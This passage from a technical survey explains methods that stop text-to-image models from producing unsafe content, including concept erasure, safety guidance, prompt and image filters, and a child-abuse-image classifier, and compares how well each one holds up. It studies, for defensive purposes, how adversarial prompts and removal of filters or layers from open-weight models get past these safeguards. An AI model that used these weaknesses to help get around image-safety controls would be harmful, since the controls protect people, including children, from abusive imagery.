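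The method takes the names of the target and anchor concepts and a set of prompts, from which the original model generates the training pictures. A simpler variant labels pictures of the anchor with the target's name and trains on them in the ordinary way. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a restudy of the method, found that this variant learned more slowly and at best matched the main one. It also reports that ablating a concept takes under five minutes.

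The method worked about equally well for Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" as the anchor. Both are sensible replacements, so the test does not show what happens with a poor one. A close anchor also has a drawback, since teaching the model a new meaning for one name can affect its neighbours, as *All but One* points out.

### Solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly in less than a minute, whereas fine-tuning finds them in many small steps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) apply it to the cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Because each matrix W only multiplies a text vector, finding its new weights is an ordinary least-squares problem.

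The developer supplies a list E of concepts to erase, a replacement for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. If cᵢ is the text vector of an erased concept, cᵢ* that of its replacement and W₀ the original matrix, the output for cᵢ should become vᵢ = W₀cᵢ*. The objective is

minimise over W: Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution

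W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

For an artist's style, the replacement can be "art". For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt.

A small example with invented vectors of two numbers shows how this works. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that every vector initially comes out unchanged. The developer wants to erase "Van Gogh", with the vector (1, 0), by mapping it to "art", with the vector (0, 1), and to preserve "Monet", with the vector (1, 1). Writing matrices row by row, the first bracket is

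[0 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [1 1; 2 1]

and the second is

[1 0; 0 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [2 1; 1 1], with the inverse [1 −1; −1 2].

Their product is W = [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the two numbers in any vector. "Van Gogh" now comes out as (0, 1), the old output for "art", and "Monet" is still (1, 1), so both demands are fully met. But "art" was on neither list, and it now comes out as (1, 0), the old output for "Van Gogh".

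Adding "art" to the preserved list does not fully solve the problem. The same calculation then gives W = [1/3 1/3; 2/3 2/3], which maps "Van Gogh" to (1/3, 2/3), only two thirds of the way to its replacement. It also moves "Monet" to (2/3, 4/3) and "art" to (1/3, 2/3). In two dimensions, W cannot satisfy all three requirements exactly, so the solution spreads the error over all of them.

Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 numbers, which leaves far more room. But the vectors in a short list don't span the whole space, so the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in UCE's objective that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

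Erasing enough concepts eventually degrades the model's images of unrelated subjects. Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists and erased growing numbers of them from the model while preserving the rest. The FID on everyday captions stayed close to the original model's 14.5 for up to 100 erasures, but it was 72 at 500.

### Training on unwanted pictures

ESD, concept ablation and UCE identify the unwanted concept by its name, while other methods learn from pictures of it. The simplest of these is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on those pictures. The error has no upper limit, so the training has no natural end, and it can ruin weights that other concepts depend on.

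Task vectors take a detour. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted concept, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ₀ − α · (θ_concept − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_concept for those of the fine-tuned copy, and α for the size of the step. The subtraction is not tied to a particular prompt, which is an advantage if users can describe the concept in many ways.

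Preference optimisation trains on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures for the same prompt. Let d_safe be the amount by which the edited model's noise-prediction error on the safe picture exceeds the original model's error, and d_unsafe the same for the unsafe picture. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β · (d_unsafe − d_safe))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Training lowers the loss by making the unsafe picture harder for the model to reconstruct relative to the safe one. Once the gap is large, σ is close to 1 and the pressure fades, which gradient ascent lacks. The loss depends only on the gap, though, so it can fall even while the model gets worse at both pictures. AlignGuard trains its safety modules on such pairs. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation, in which the training program scores pictures that the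 model generates.

For child sexual abuse material, developers cannot lawfully use real examples and have to rely on names or on lawful pictures of related content.

### Searching for surviving triggers during training

A method that trains on one phrase can meet its training goal by breaking only the link between that phrase and the concept. The network may still draw the concept in response to a synonym, an indirect description or apparent nonsense. Adding synonyms to the training helps only with those the developer thinks of. In adversarially trained erasure, the program therefore searches automatically for an input that brings the concept back, trains the model against it, and repeats the process.

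AdvUnlearn (2024) does this in two nested loops. The inner loop looks for the input that best revives the concept in the current model, and the outer loop updates the weights with ESD's loss on that input. Training against ever stranger inputs could damage the model, so the outer loop also includes a second loss. Xie and colleagues give it as

retain loss = average over retained prompts c of ‖ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, c)‖²

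which keeps the predictions for a set of harmless prompts close to the original ones. The developer has to supply these prompts along with the name of the concept.

AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, not the denoising network. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn's developers tried different layers of both and found that editing the encoder resisted adversarial prompts best. One plausible reason is that every prompt passes through the encoder. Receler, another method built on ESD, also trains against adversarial prompts, but it puts the changes into small added modules and limits them to the parts of the picture where the concept appears.

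STEREO, also from 2024, separates the search from the final edit. It first alternates between erasing the concept and finding an input that revives it, saving each input it finds. It then returns to the original weights and erases the concept once, using all the saved inputs. This avoids the damage that builds up over many rounds of editing. Both methods take longer than ESD because each round includes a search, and neither can rule out that the search missed some inputs that revive the concept.

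### Retraining the text encoder on safe and unsafe pairs

Safe-CLIP moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards those of harmless ones, and targets unsafe content in general instead of a single named concept. Its training examples each contain a safe text, an unsafe text, and a matching picture for each text. Kim and Qi note that an encoder changed this way can also work in other image models that use CLIP, whereas an edited denoising network works only in its own model.

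Safe-CLIP needs a large and carefully chosen collection of pairs, whereas ESD needs only a single word. That collection also determines what Safe-CLIP is trained to treat as unsafe. Its portability is limited because some newer image models use other encoders, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can put the original CLIP back.

### From one concept to a hundred

A company may want to block hundreds of celebrities or artists. Editing a model for one name at a time causes damage that accumulates, while training on all the names together makes the edits interfere with one another. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems in three steps.

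MACE first uses a least-squares edit like UCE's to make the words around the name behave as if the prompt contained a more general term. Erasing the name's own vector is not enough, because in a text encoder each word's vector takes in information from the other words in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end of the prompt, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

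The second step handles the name itself. For each concept, the original model generates eight pictures, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in them. MACE then trains a small LoRA module to weaken the attention between those regions and the name. The training concentrates on the later part of denoising, because portraits of any man called Bill look much the same at the start, and changes there would affect all of them. The last step merges the modules into one set of weights, using another least-squares calculation to fit the merged matrix to each module's output.

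Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from a model and ran a face classifier on the pictures it generated. The classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 4 per cent of their pictures, down from 96 per cent, and 100 other celebrities in 85 per cent, down from 94 per cent. When the team simply averaged the modules and did not concentrate on the later steps, recognition of the other celebrities fell to 32 per cent.

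*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to solving for the weights directly. UCE balances erasure against preservation, so the preserved concepts always shift a little, and the shifts add up over many erasures. SPEED allows only changes that leave the preserved concepts exactly as they are. It replaces the weight change Δ with ΔP, where the matrix P projects onto the null space of C₀, the matrix whose columns are the preserved text vectors. This null space consists of the directions orthogonal to every preserved vector, so (ΔP)C₀ = 0.

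In the two-dimensional example, preserving "Monet" leaves one free direction, (1, −1), and the erasure can still be made along it. Preserving "art" as well leaves no free direction, so no edit is possible. On a larger scale, a long list of preserved concepts uses up the free directions in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list. They calculate how much an unrestricted erasure would shift each concept and keep only those that would shift more than average. They then add slight variations of these concepts. They also hold the vectors for the marker that opens each prompt and the empty prompt used for guidance exactly fixed, because both occur in every generation.

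They compared the methods on 100 erased and 100 preserved celebrities:

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.2% | 89.7% | – |
| Concept ablation | 42.9% | 58.8% | 9,000 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.1 |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 |

UCE has a perfect score in the first column, but the edited model could hardly draw the other celebrities either, and its CLIP score on everyday captions fell by half. UCE had good results with 100 artists, but in that test Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 others, and the length of that list probably explains part of the difference. SPEED is much faster than MACE, with only a modest difference in quality. A service that receives new removal requests every day could run SPEED each time, while MACE's half an hour per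 update is still practical for a model that changes once a month.

### Carrying the methods over to newer models

Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a U-Net to predict noise. Newer models predict a velocity instead. They also process text and image in one sequence, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that ESD-x, UCE and MACE edit. Kumar and colleagues, studying offensive lettering in generated images, called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3.

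That holds only for the original code. Guidance works with velocities just as it does with noise, so v can replace ε̂ in ESD's target. EraseAnything, a method for the flow-matching model Flux, does this with LoRA modules. It alternates between two problems, using the objectives that *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) sets out. At the lower level, it erases the concept with the velocity version of ESD's loss and a penalty on attention to the concept's name. At the upper level, it repairs the model's performance on a set of unrelated concepts. The developer therefore has to supply examples of what to keep as well as what to erase.

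Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and similar models have a small layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image network. BLOCK, the method in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026), replaces this layer with a wider one trained to give the same output while using only a few of its internal features at a time. The developer then finds the features that respond to a concept and redirects them. Training the new layer requires only prompts and the text encoder, not the image network, which has billions of weights. On Flux, BLOCK removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the other methods tested. Kumar and colleagues stress that users cannot detach the new layer as they could an added filter, but anyone who has the original model can restore the old layer.

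Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPSD-Erase* that erasure often fails because of the half-finished pictures used in training. Concept ablation, for example, trains on pictures from the original model. Once edited, the model takes a different path from noise to picture, through half-finished pictures it never trained on. Zheng and colleagues measured the error at each step in edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With concept ablation, the error grew as the path moved away from the original one, while with UCE it remained substantial throughout.

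OPSD-Erase trains on the edited model's own path. The model generates a picture from a prompt c₁ that contains the unwanted concept. At each state x on the way, the training program compares the model's next step μ(x, c₁) with the step μ₀(x, c₂) that the frozen original would take from the same state for a safe prompt c₂:

loss = Σ over steps of ½ · ‖μ(x, c₁) − μ₀(x, c₂)‖²

The edited model also has to match the original model given the same prompt, for a third set of prompts unrelated to the concept. The loss compares steps rather than noise predictions, so it works for both diffusion and flow-matching models. The developer needs pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, and the test on sexual content used about 2,000 pairs.

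ESD had already used half-finished pictures from the edited model in 2023, so this part of OPSD-Erase is not entirely new. OPSD-Erase adds a safe replacement and covers every step of the path. Zheng and colleagues did not include ESD in their step-by-step measurement, so it is hard to tell how much each element contributes.

OPSD-Erase's developers tested it on Z-Image, a flow-matching model, against their own adaptation of ESD. For seven categories of unsafe content together, the unsafe output rate fell from 12.2 to 4.1 per cent with OPSD-Erase and to 1.3 per cent with the adapted ESD. But with the adapted ESD, the model largely stopped following prompts. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt specifies, fell from 61 to 14, compared with a fall to 55 with OPSD-Erase.

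In another test, Zheng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects at once, replacing bananas with apples and cats with dogs, for example. An automatic judge found none of the ten in the OPSD-Erase model's pictures, while the adapted ESD still drew them in 3 to 50 per cent of cases. Erasing the objects one after another also worked. These results are impressive, but each object had a hand-picked replacement of a similar kind, and hate or harassment has no such obvious counterpart. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor replacement can teach the model something unnatural or biased, and that their method needs more computation than simpler ones because it generates pictures during training.

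### Filtered and edited models side by side

Several studies have run the I2P prompts through the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, edited versions of it, and a version 2 model trained on filtered data, and checked the resulting images with the detector NudeNet. The first two columns are now mainly of historical interest, and the third comes from *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Gandikota and colleagues counted images with exposed body parts, whereas the other two studies counted each exposed body part, so one image could add several to the total. The last column includes only buttocks, female breasts and genitals from the 2025 count.

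| Model | ESD paper, 2023 (images) | MACE paper, 2024 (body parts) | Xiong and colleagues, 2025 (body parts) | Explicit parts only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unfiltered | 796 | 743 | 751 | 321 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, strict filter | 417 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, looser filter | – | 586 | 515 | 157 |
| 1.4 edited with concept ablation | – | 838 | 215 | 66 |
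| 1.4 edited with UCE | – | 182 | 165 | 43 |
| 1.4 edited with MACE | – | 111 | 123 | 36 |
| 1.4 edited with ESD-u | 134 | 123 | 55 | 21 |

With one exception, the edited models produced much less nudity than the filtered ones. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found the same pattern, with 376 detections for version 1.4, 197 for version 2.1 and 22 for its own edited model.

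The totals understate how well filtering worked, because most of the detections for version 2.1 are bellies, feet, armpits and male chests, which a filter for sexual images was never meant to remove. Version 2.1 produced 31 per cent fewer detections than version 1.4 overall, but 51 per cent fewer when only explicit parts are counted. ESD-u still did much better, reducing explicit detections by 93 per cent.

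The choice of filtered model also affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues describe version 2.1 as trained from scratch on data without explicit content, but it is version 2.0 fine-tuned on less strictly filtered data, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 both use a different text encoder from version 1.4. None of these studies retrained version 1.4 on filtered data with everything else unchanged, so the table compares particular models rather than filtering and editing in general. The edits also targeted nudity specifically, and the prompts were not written to defeat them.

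The results for a single method vary widely between studies. Concept ablation made the model worse than the original in a 2024 study but removed 71 per cent of the detections in a 2025 study. Neither study explains the difference, but the choice of replacement concept could have a large effect. *ConceptPrune* (2024), which switches off the neurons most involved in drawing a concept, reports a reduction of 94 per cent for its own method and 88 per cent for ESD. The ESD figure is the one Gandikota and colleagues had reported for a stronger setting of η than the one in the table.

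Zheng and colleagues' evaluation has no filtered model, but it includes newer edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the share of pictures with nudity for I2P prompts about sexual content, as well as quality on harmless prompts:

| Model | Unsafe output rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.7% | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| ESD | 31.2% | 26.9 | 31.2 |
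| UCE | 8.2% | 27.2 | 30.9 |
| MACE | 7.1% | 27.0 | 28.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.7% | 29.7 | 28.9 |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.5% | 27.2 | 30.8 |

AdvUnlearn has a low rate but produces somewhat worse pictures, while OPSD-Erase stays close to the original model on both measures of quality. The result for ESD is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, and even with another test in the same paper, in which a different detector flagged 54.5 per cent of pictures for sexual prompts as unsafe before ESD and 16.4 per cent after it. Zheng and colleagues took some baseline settings from earlier work, and one of those tests may have used ESD-x, which Xiong and colleagues found far weaker against nudity than ESD-u (410 detections compared with 55).

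## Safeguards that act while an image is being generated

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and change the calculation that produces each image. This takes little or no training, and the developer can adjust the safeguard at any time.

### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

The simplest method is a negative prompt, which names something the picture should not show. A negative prompt n takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

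guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, n) + s · (ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, n))

In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 for one number in the latent without a prompt and 0.3 with one, which gave a guided value of 0.95. If it predicts 0.4 for the negative prompt "nudity", the guided value becomes 0.4 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.35. Using a negative prompt needs no extra computation, because the sampler already makes two predictions per step. But the setting s controls both how closely the picture follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids nudity. The sampler also steers away from nudity for every prompt, even one for a bowl of fruit.

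Safe Latent Diffusion (2022) keeps the ordinary guided prediction and subtracts a separate safety term. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gives it as

safe prediction = guided prediction − γ · (ε̂(zₜ, h) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅))

where h is a description of the unsafe content. The sampler computes γ separately for each number in the latent, and γ is zero wherever the picture is not heading towards that content. With γ = 2, the value in the example is 0.95 − 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.55. For the bowl of fruit, γ should be zero almost everywhere, so the picture hardly changes.

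The developer sets the strength, which scales γ, and the warm-up, which is the number of initial steps without the safety term. Early steps mostly determine an image's layout and later steps its details, so a long warm-up keeps the composition close to the original but leaves fewer steps to remove unsafe content. Across the four presets, from Weak to Max, the strength increases and the warm-up shortens, and Max applies the safety term from the first step.

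*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* tests all four presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 151 adversarial prompts for nudity. The share of pictures that passed was 25 per cent both without a safeguard and with Weak, 32 per cent with Medium, 59 per cent with Strong and 68 per cent with Max. The FID on everyday captions, measured against the unprotected model's own pictures, rose from 11 with Weak to 18 with Max, so the stronger presets also changed harmless pictures more. On a separate set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, the share of fully unsafe pictures rose from 64 per cent without a safeguard to 73 per cent with Weak.

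### Editing the prompt's vectors

SAFREE acts on the text vectors before they reach the denoising network. It takes the vectors for a list of unsafe words and finds the space they span, then removes the part of any suspicious prompt vector that lies in this space. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unsafe space, the projection is

p_safe = p − UUᵀp

Suppose the unsafe space is one direction, (1, 0), and a word in the prompt has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The projection removes the unsafe component, leaving (0, 0.8), which keeps the rest of the word's meaning. Embedding Sanitizer, a module placed after the text encoder, instead scores each piece of the prompt for harmfulness and adjusts its vector based on the score.

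SAFREE did better than the Max preset on the 151 prompts, with 71 per cent of pictures passing, and its FID of 9 was half the preset's. It works less well when it has to block many things at once. Across seven categories of harm, an average of 54.5 per cent of pictures passed when SAFREE targeted one category at a time, and 41.9 per cent when it targeted all seven together. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* attributes the drop largely to pictures that no longer showed anything relevant to the prompt. This is to be expected from the projection, since a longer list of unsafe words spans a larger space and more of each prompt falls inside it.

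### Safe denoisers

Safe denoisers use a collection of unsafe pictures instead of a list of words. When a network removes noise, its best guess at the clean picture is an average over all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. Let w be the probability that the picture behind the noise is unsafe. The best guess x̂ is then a mixture of the best guesses for the unsafe and the safe pictures:

x̂ = w · x̂_unsafe + (1 − w) · x̂_safe

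Solving for the safe part gives

x̂_safe = x̂ + w / (1 − w) · (x̂ − x̂_unsafe)

The network supplies x̂, and the program estimates the unsafe part from the collection. If w is 0.2, the network's estimate for some value is 0.5, and the unsafe estimate is 0.9, then the corrected value is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4. When w is close to zero, the correction almost disappears, so harmless pictures should change little.

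The equation is exact, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the collection, which cannot contain every unsafe picture or lawfully include child sexual abuse material. In the tests, adding a safe denoiser to SAFREE made little difference for nudity. It helped more when the developer targeted all seven categories at once, raising the average share of pictures that passed from 41.9 to 50.0 per cent.

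### Steering hidden activations

Guidance is poorly suited to distilled models such as FLUX.1 [schnell], because their samplers have no separate predictions to combine. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) instead changes the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

For nudity, the researchers wrote 135 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned it. They ran both prompts of each pair with the same starting noise and recorded the activations for the text at selected layers. The average difference between the two, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v. During generation, the program subtracts it from the activations X:

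X_steered = X − α · v, with α = γ · η · c

γ is a fixed strength. The factor c measures how similar the prompt is to the concept; it is capped, and is zero for unrelated prompts. The factor η comes from a small classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is still present in the activations. It is roughly p / (1 − p), also capped, so it rises from 1 at p = 0.5 to 4 at p = 0.8, and the steering fades once the concept has gone.

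The researchers needed only one vector per layer, computed at the first denoising step and reused at all the others. Vectors from FLUX.1 [schnell] also worked almost as well in the undistilled FLUX.1 [dev] as that model's own. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in pictures for the I2P prompts:

| Safeguard | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 605 |
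| Concept ablation | 342 | 344 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |
| UCE | 364 | 173 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |

On [schnell], SHIFT left less than a third as many detections as the best weight edit, while FID and CLIP score barely changed. On [dev], its lead over UCE was small. Konovalova and colleagues note that several of the competing methods were designed for Stable Diffusion and had no recommended settings for Flux, so better settings might reduce SHIFT's lead on [schnell].

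When Konovalova and colleagues used SHIFT to steer away from seven categories of harm at once, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 40.6 to 14.0 per cent, though it was still 20.8 per cent for sexual prompts. Small objects were harder to remove. In one test, steering at the highest strength tested reduced the share of pictures showing glasses only from 93 to 52 per cent, and it changed the pictures considerably in other ways. They recommend that hosted services use SHIFT alongside weight editing, because SHIFT does not remove the concept from the weights.

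### Choosing when and where to intervene

All these methods treat a category such as "sexual content" as roughly one concept. Example-based spatial guidance, from November 2026, divides it into narrower groups, such as naked bodies and sexual acts. For each group, the developer supplies unsafe keywords, safe replacements such as "clothed person" and, optionally, example pictures.

At each step, the program first checks whether the picture is heading towards the unsafe category. It takes the difference that the user's prompt makes to the noise prediction and the difference that the unsafe category makes, and measures the angle between them. Once the two are similar enough, the safeguard switches on and stays on. The program then uses the network's attention layers to find the parts of the picture that respond to each group's keywords or examples, and assigns every location to the group with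 the strongest response. This gives a mask M for each group f, and the prediction becomes

safe prediction = guided prediction + s · Σ M_f · (ε̂(zₜ, safe_f) − ε̂(zₜ, unsafe_f))

where s is the strength. Inside the mask, the picture moves away from the unsafe content and towards its replacement, while other areas are mostly left alone. Each group requires two more predictions per step, which would make generation slow. But with only 10 steps the method was at least as safe as the other generation-time methods with 50, and ran about three times as fast.

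The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. A vision-language model classified each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the test, for instance because no recognisable person remained. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed, counting partly unsafe ones as passes. RECE, like UCE, edits the model's weights by solving for the new values directly.

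| Safeguard | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | – |
| ESD | 85.9 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 64.9 | 4.9 |
| UCE | 82.4 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 11.5 |
| RECE | 90.1 | 54.4 | 79.4 | 70.2 | 10.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (Max) | 87.3 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 | 18.5 |
| SAFREE | 87.3 | 83.5 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 9.0 |
| SAFREE with safe denoiser | 90.1 | 81.0 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 7.4 |
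| Example-based spatial guidance | 97.2 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 97.4 | 6.3 |

Example-based guidance has the highest score on all four sets, and only ESD changes ordinary pictures less. The comparison leaves out newer weight-editing methods such as AdvUnlearn and OPSD-Erase, so it does not show that guidance outperforms weight editing in general.

Counting irrelevant pictures separately changes the ranking. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE produced no fully unsafe pictures, and a simple nudity detector would probably have given it a near-perfect score. But 46 per cent of its pictures were irrelevant, so much of its apparent safety came from the model failing to draw what the prompt described.

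The results for other kinds of harm are less certain. Across seven I2P categories, the average share of pictures that passed rose from 35.0 to 73.6 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for SAFREE. The largest gains over SAFREE were for hate and harassment, where the judge agreed with human raters on only 79 and 70 per cent of pictures respectively, compared with 93 per cent for sexual pictures. Each category had only 60 prompts, so a single picture changes its score by almost two points.

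The method also works on Stable Diffusion 3, where the I2P average rose from 41 to 65 per cent. For prompts that describe something harmful through metaphor, the figure rose from 26 to 51 per cent, so about half of those images still failed, even though the example images are meant to catch such prompts.

### Filters on prompts and finished images

A service can also add filters before and after the model. The checker shipped with Stable Diffusion converts each finished picture into a CLIP vector and compares it with stored vectors for a list of sexual concepts. If the picture's vector is too similar to any of the stored ones, the user gets a black picture instead. The list doesn't include violence, so the checker lets violent pictures through.

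OpenAI uses more elaborate filters for its closed models. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that check the request before generation, and a model trained to reason about content policies that checks uploaded pictures, prompts and outputs. OpenAI tested these filters with 3,112 adversarial prompts. An automatic grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures violated company policy. The prompt filter caught 77.2 per cent of these, the image filter 87.3 per cent, and the two together 96.1 per cent. Both filters missed the remaining 27 pictures, or 0.9 per cent of all those generated.

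If the two filters' mistakes were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same pictures. Both actually missed 27, which suggests that they overlook some of the same things, but not many, so it is well worth running both.

An image model's own training affects how well the filters work, so a filter's detection rate cannot be carried over from one model to another. In its "thinking" mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures. In this mode, 6.7 per cent of its pictures violated the policy, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. But the filters caught only 87.5 per cent of the violating pictures, probably because the remaining cases were less obvious. The share of unsafe pictures that got through was 0.8 per cent, almost the same as in the ordinary mode.

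OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results by category for two newer models. Unsafe images got through for 1.09 per cent of adversarial prompts with one model and 1.41 per cent with the other. The rate for version 2.0 in the same test was 1.64 per cent, and neither newer model's difference from it is statistically significant. Version 2.0 did better in the April test, so these rates depend on the test as well as on the safeguards.

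For sexual prompts, the better of the new models produced a safe picture in only 10 per cent of cases, and the filters blocked 89 per cent. OpenAI's protection against sexual pictures thus depends almost entirely on its filters. For hate, the same model produced a safe picture in 88 per cent of cases. OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to this set of prompts. Neither system card gives the share of harmless requests that the filters block, so how much they affect ordinary users is unknown. Ars Technica reported in October 2026 that researchers could still obtain explicit images from current closed models.

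### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse imagery

Hash lists don't include newly generated abuse images, so services need a classifier to find them. OpenAI released one in November 2026, with a model card describing its training, performance and limitations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of abuse material. The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated.

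According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on pictures uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as much abuse. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52 per cent as many flags makes each flag 1 / 0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right. Reviewers would have roughly half as many pictures to check.

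Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image models, confirmed that 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. One in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the classifier works better on drawings than on photographs.

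The classifier is much less likely to detect abuse images of Black children than those of other children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. A service that relied on this classifier alone would leave Black children less protected, even if its overall detection rate looked good.

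Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better. They also criticise the use of US racial categories, which do not measure how people look. The model card mentions the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data.

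Access is free but restricted. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must apply and have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, which makes free safety software, offers a tool for both.

### Changing a filter and switching it off

A service can update a filter without changing the image model. Adding a hash to a list or lowering a threshold takes effect as soon as the service deploys the change to its servers, which can be the same day. Training a classifier on a new category takes longer, because people first have to label examples.

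Some newer filters avoid retraining by taking a written policy as input each time they classify something. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner works this way, and the company can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI added a category to its image filters after an expert on biological weapons found that a few of the model's pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote an image version of its biological safety policy, which its reasoning filter applied to everything that entered or left the model.

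This approach is flexible, but OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, on an open-weight model based on Safety Reasoner, reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate. Reasoning about a policy also takes more time and computation. A service with many users might therefore write a policy to deal with a new problem immediately, then train a faster classifier once it has collected enough examples.

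Users of an open-weight model can leave out the image checker, Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE or SHIFT, since the original weights work without them. The developer also cannot force users to add an improved filter to copies they have already downloaded.

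## Whether an erased concept is really gone

A weight edit, unlike a filter, is part of every copy of the edited model, but a model that no longer draws a church when asked for one may still be able to draw churches. This matters most for open-weight models, because their users can alter them.

### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, a different team from MACE's developers) distinguishes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a concept. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept that its weights still encode, while destruction-based removal reduces the model's underlying ability to draw it.

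The relation behind ESD's training target makes the difference clear. For an image x and a prompt c,

∇log P(x | c) = ∇log P(x) + ∇log P(c | x)

Avoidance changes the last term, which is the prompt's contribution. The word "church" no longer leads to churches, but the model is as likely as before to generate pictures of churches without a prompt. Destruction changes the first term on the right by lowering P(x) for all pictures of churches.

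If an edit only stops prompts from producing churches, the model should still draw them when given another cue, such as part of a picture of one. It should also respond to "church" with varied, unrelated pictures, because without useful guidance it draws whatever it would draw for an empty prompt. If the edit has destroyed the concept, the model should not draw churches from any cue. It should respond to "church" with something similar, and its pictures of related things should get worse, because they share features with churches.

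Lu and colleagues looked for these signs by applying each edit at increasing strength. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images changed gradually from the erased concept to something close to it, as expected if these edits destroy the concept. ESD produced an abrupt change to a variety of other images, which is expected if the model is avoiding the concept.

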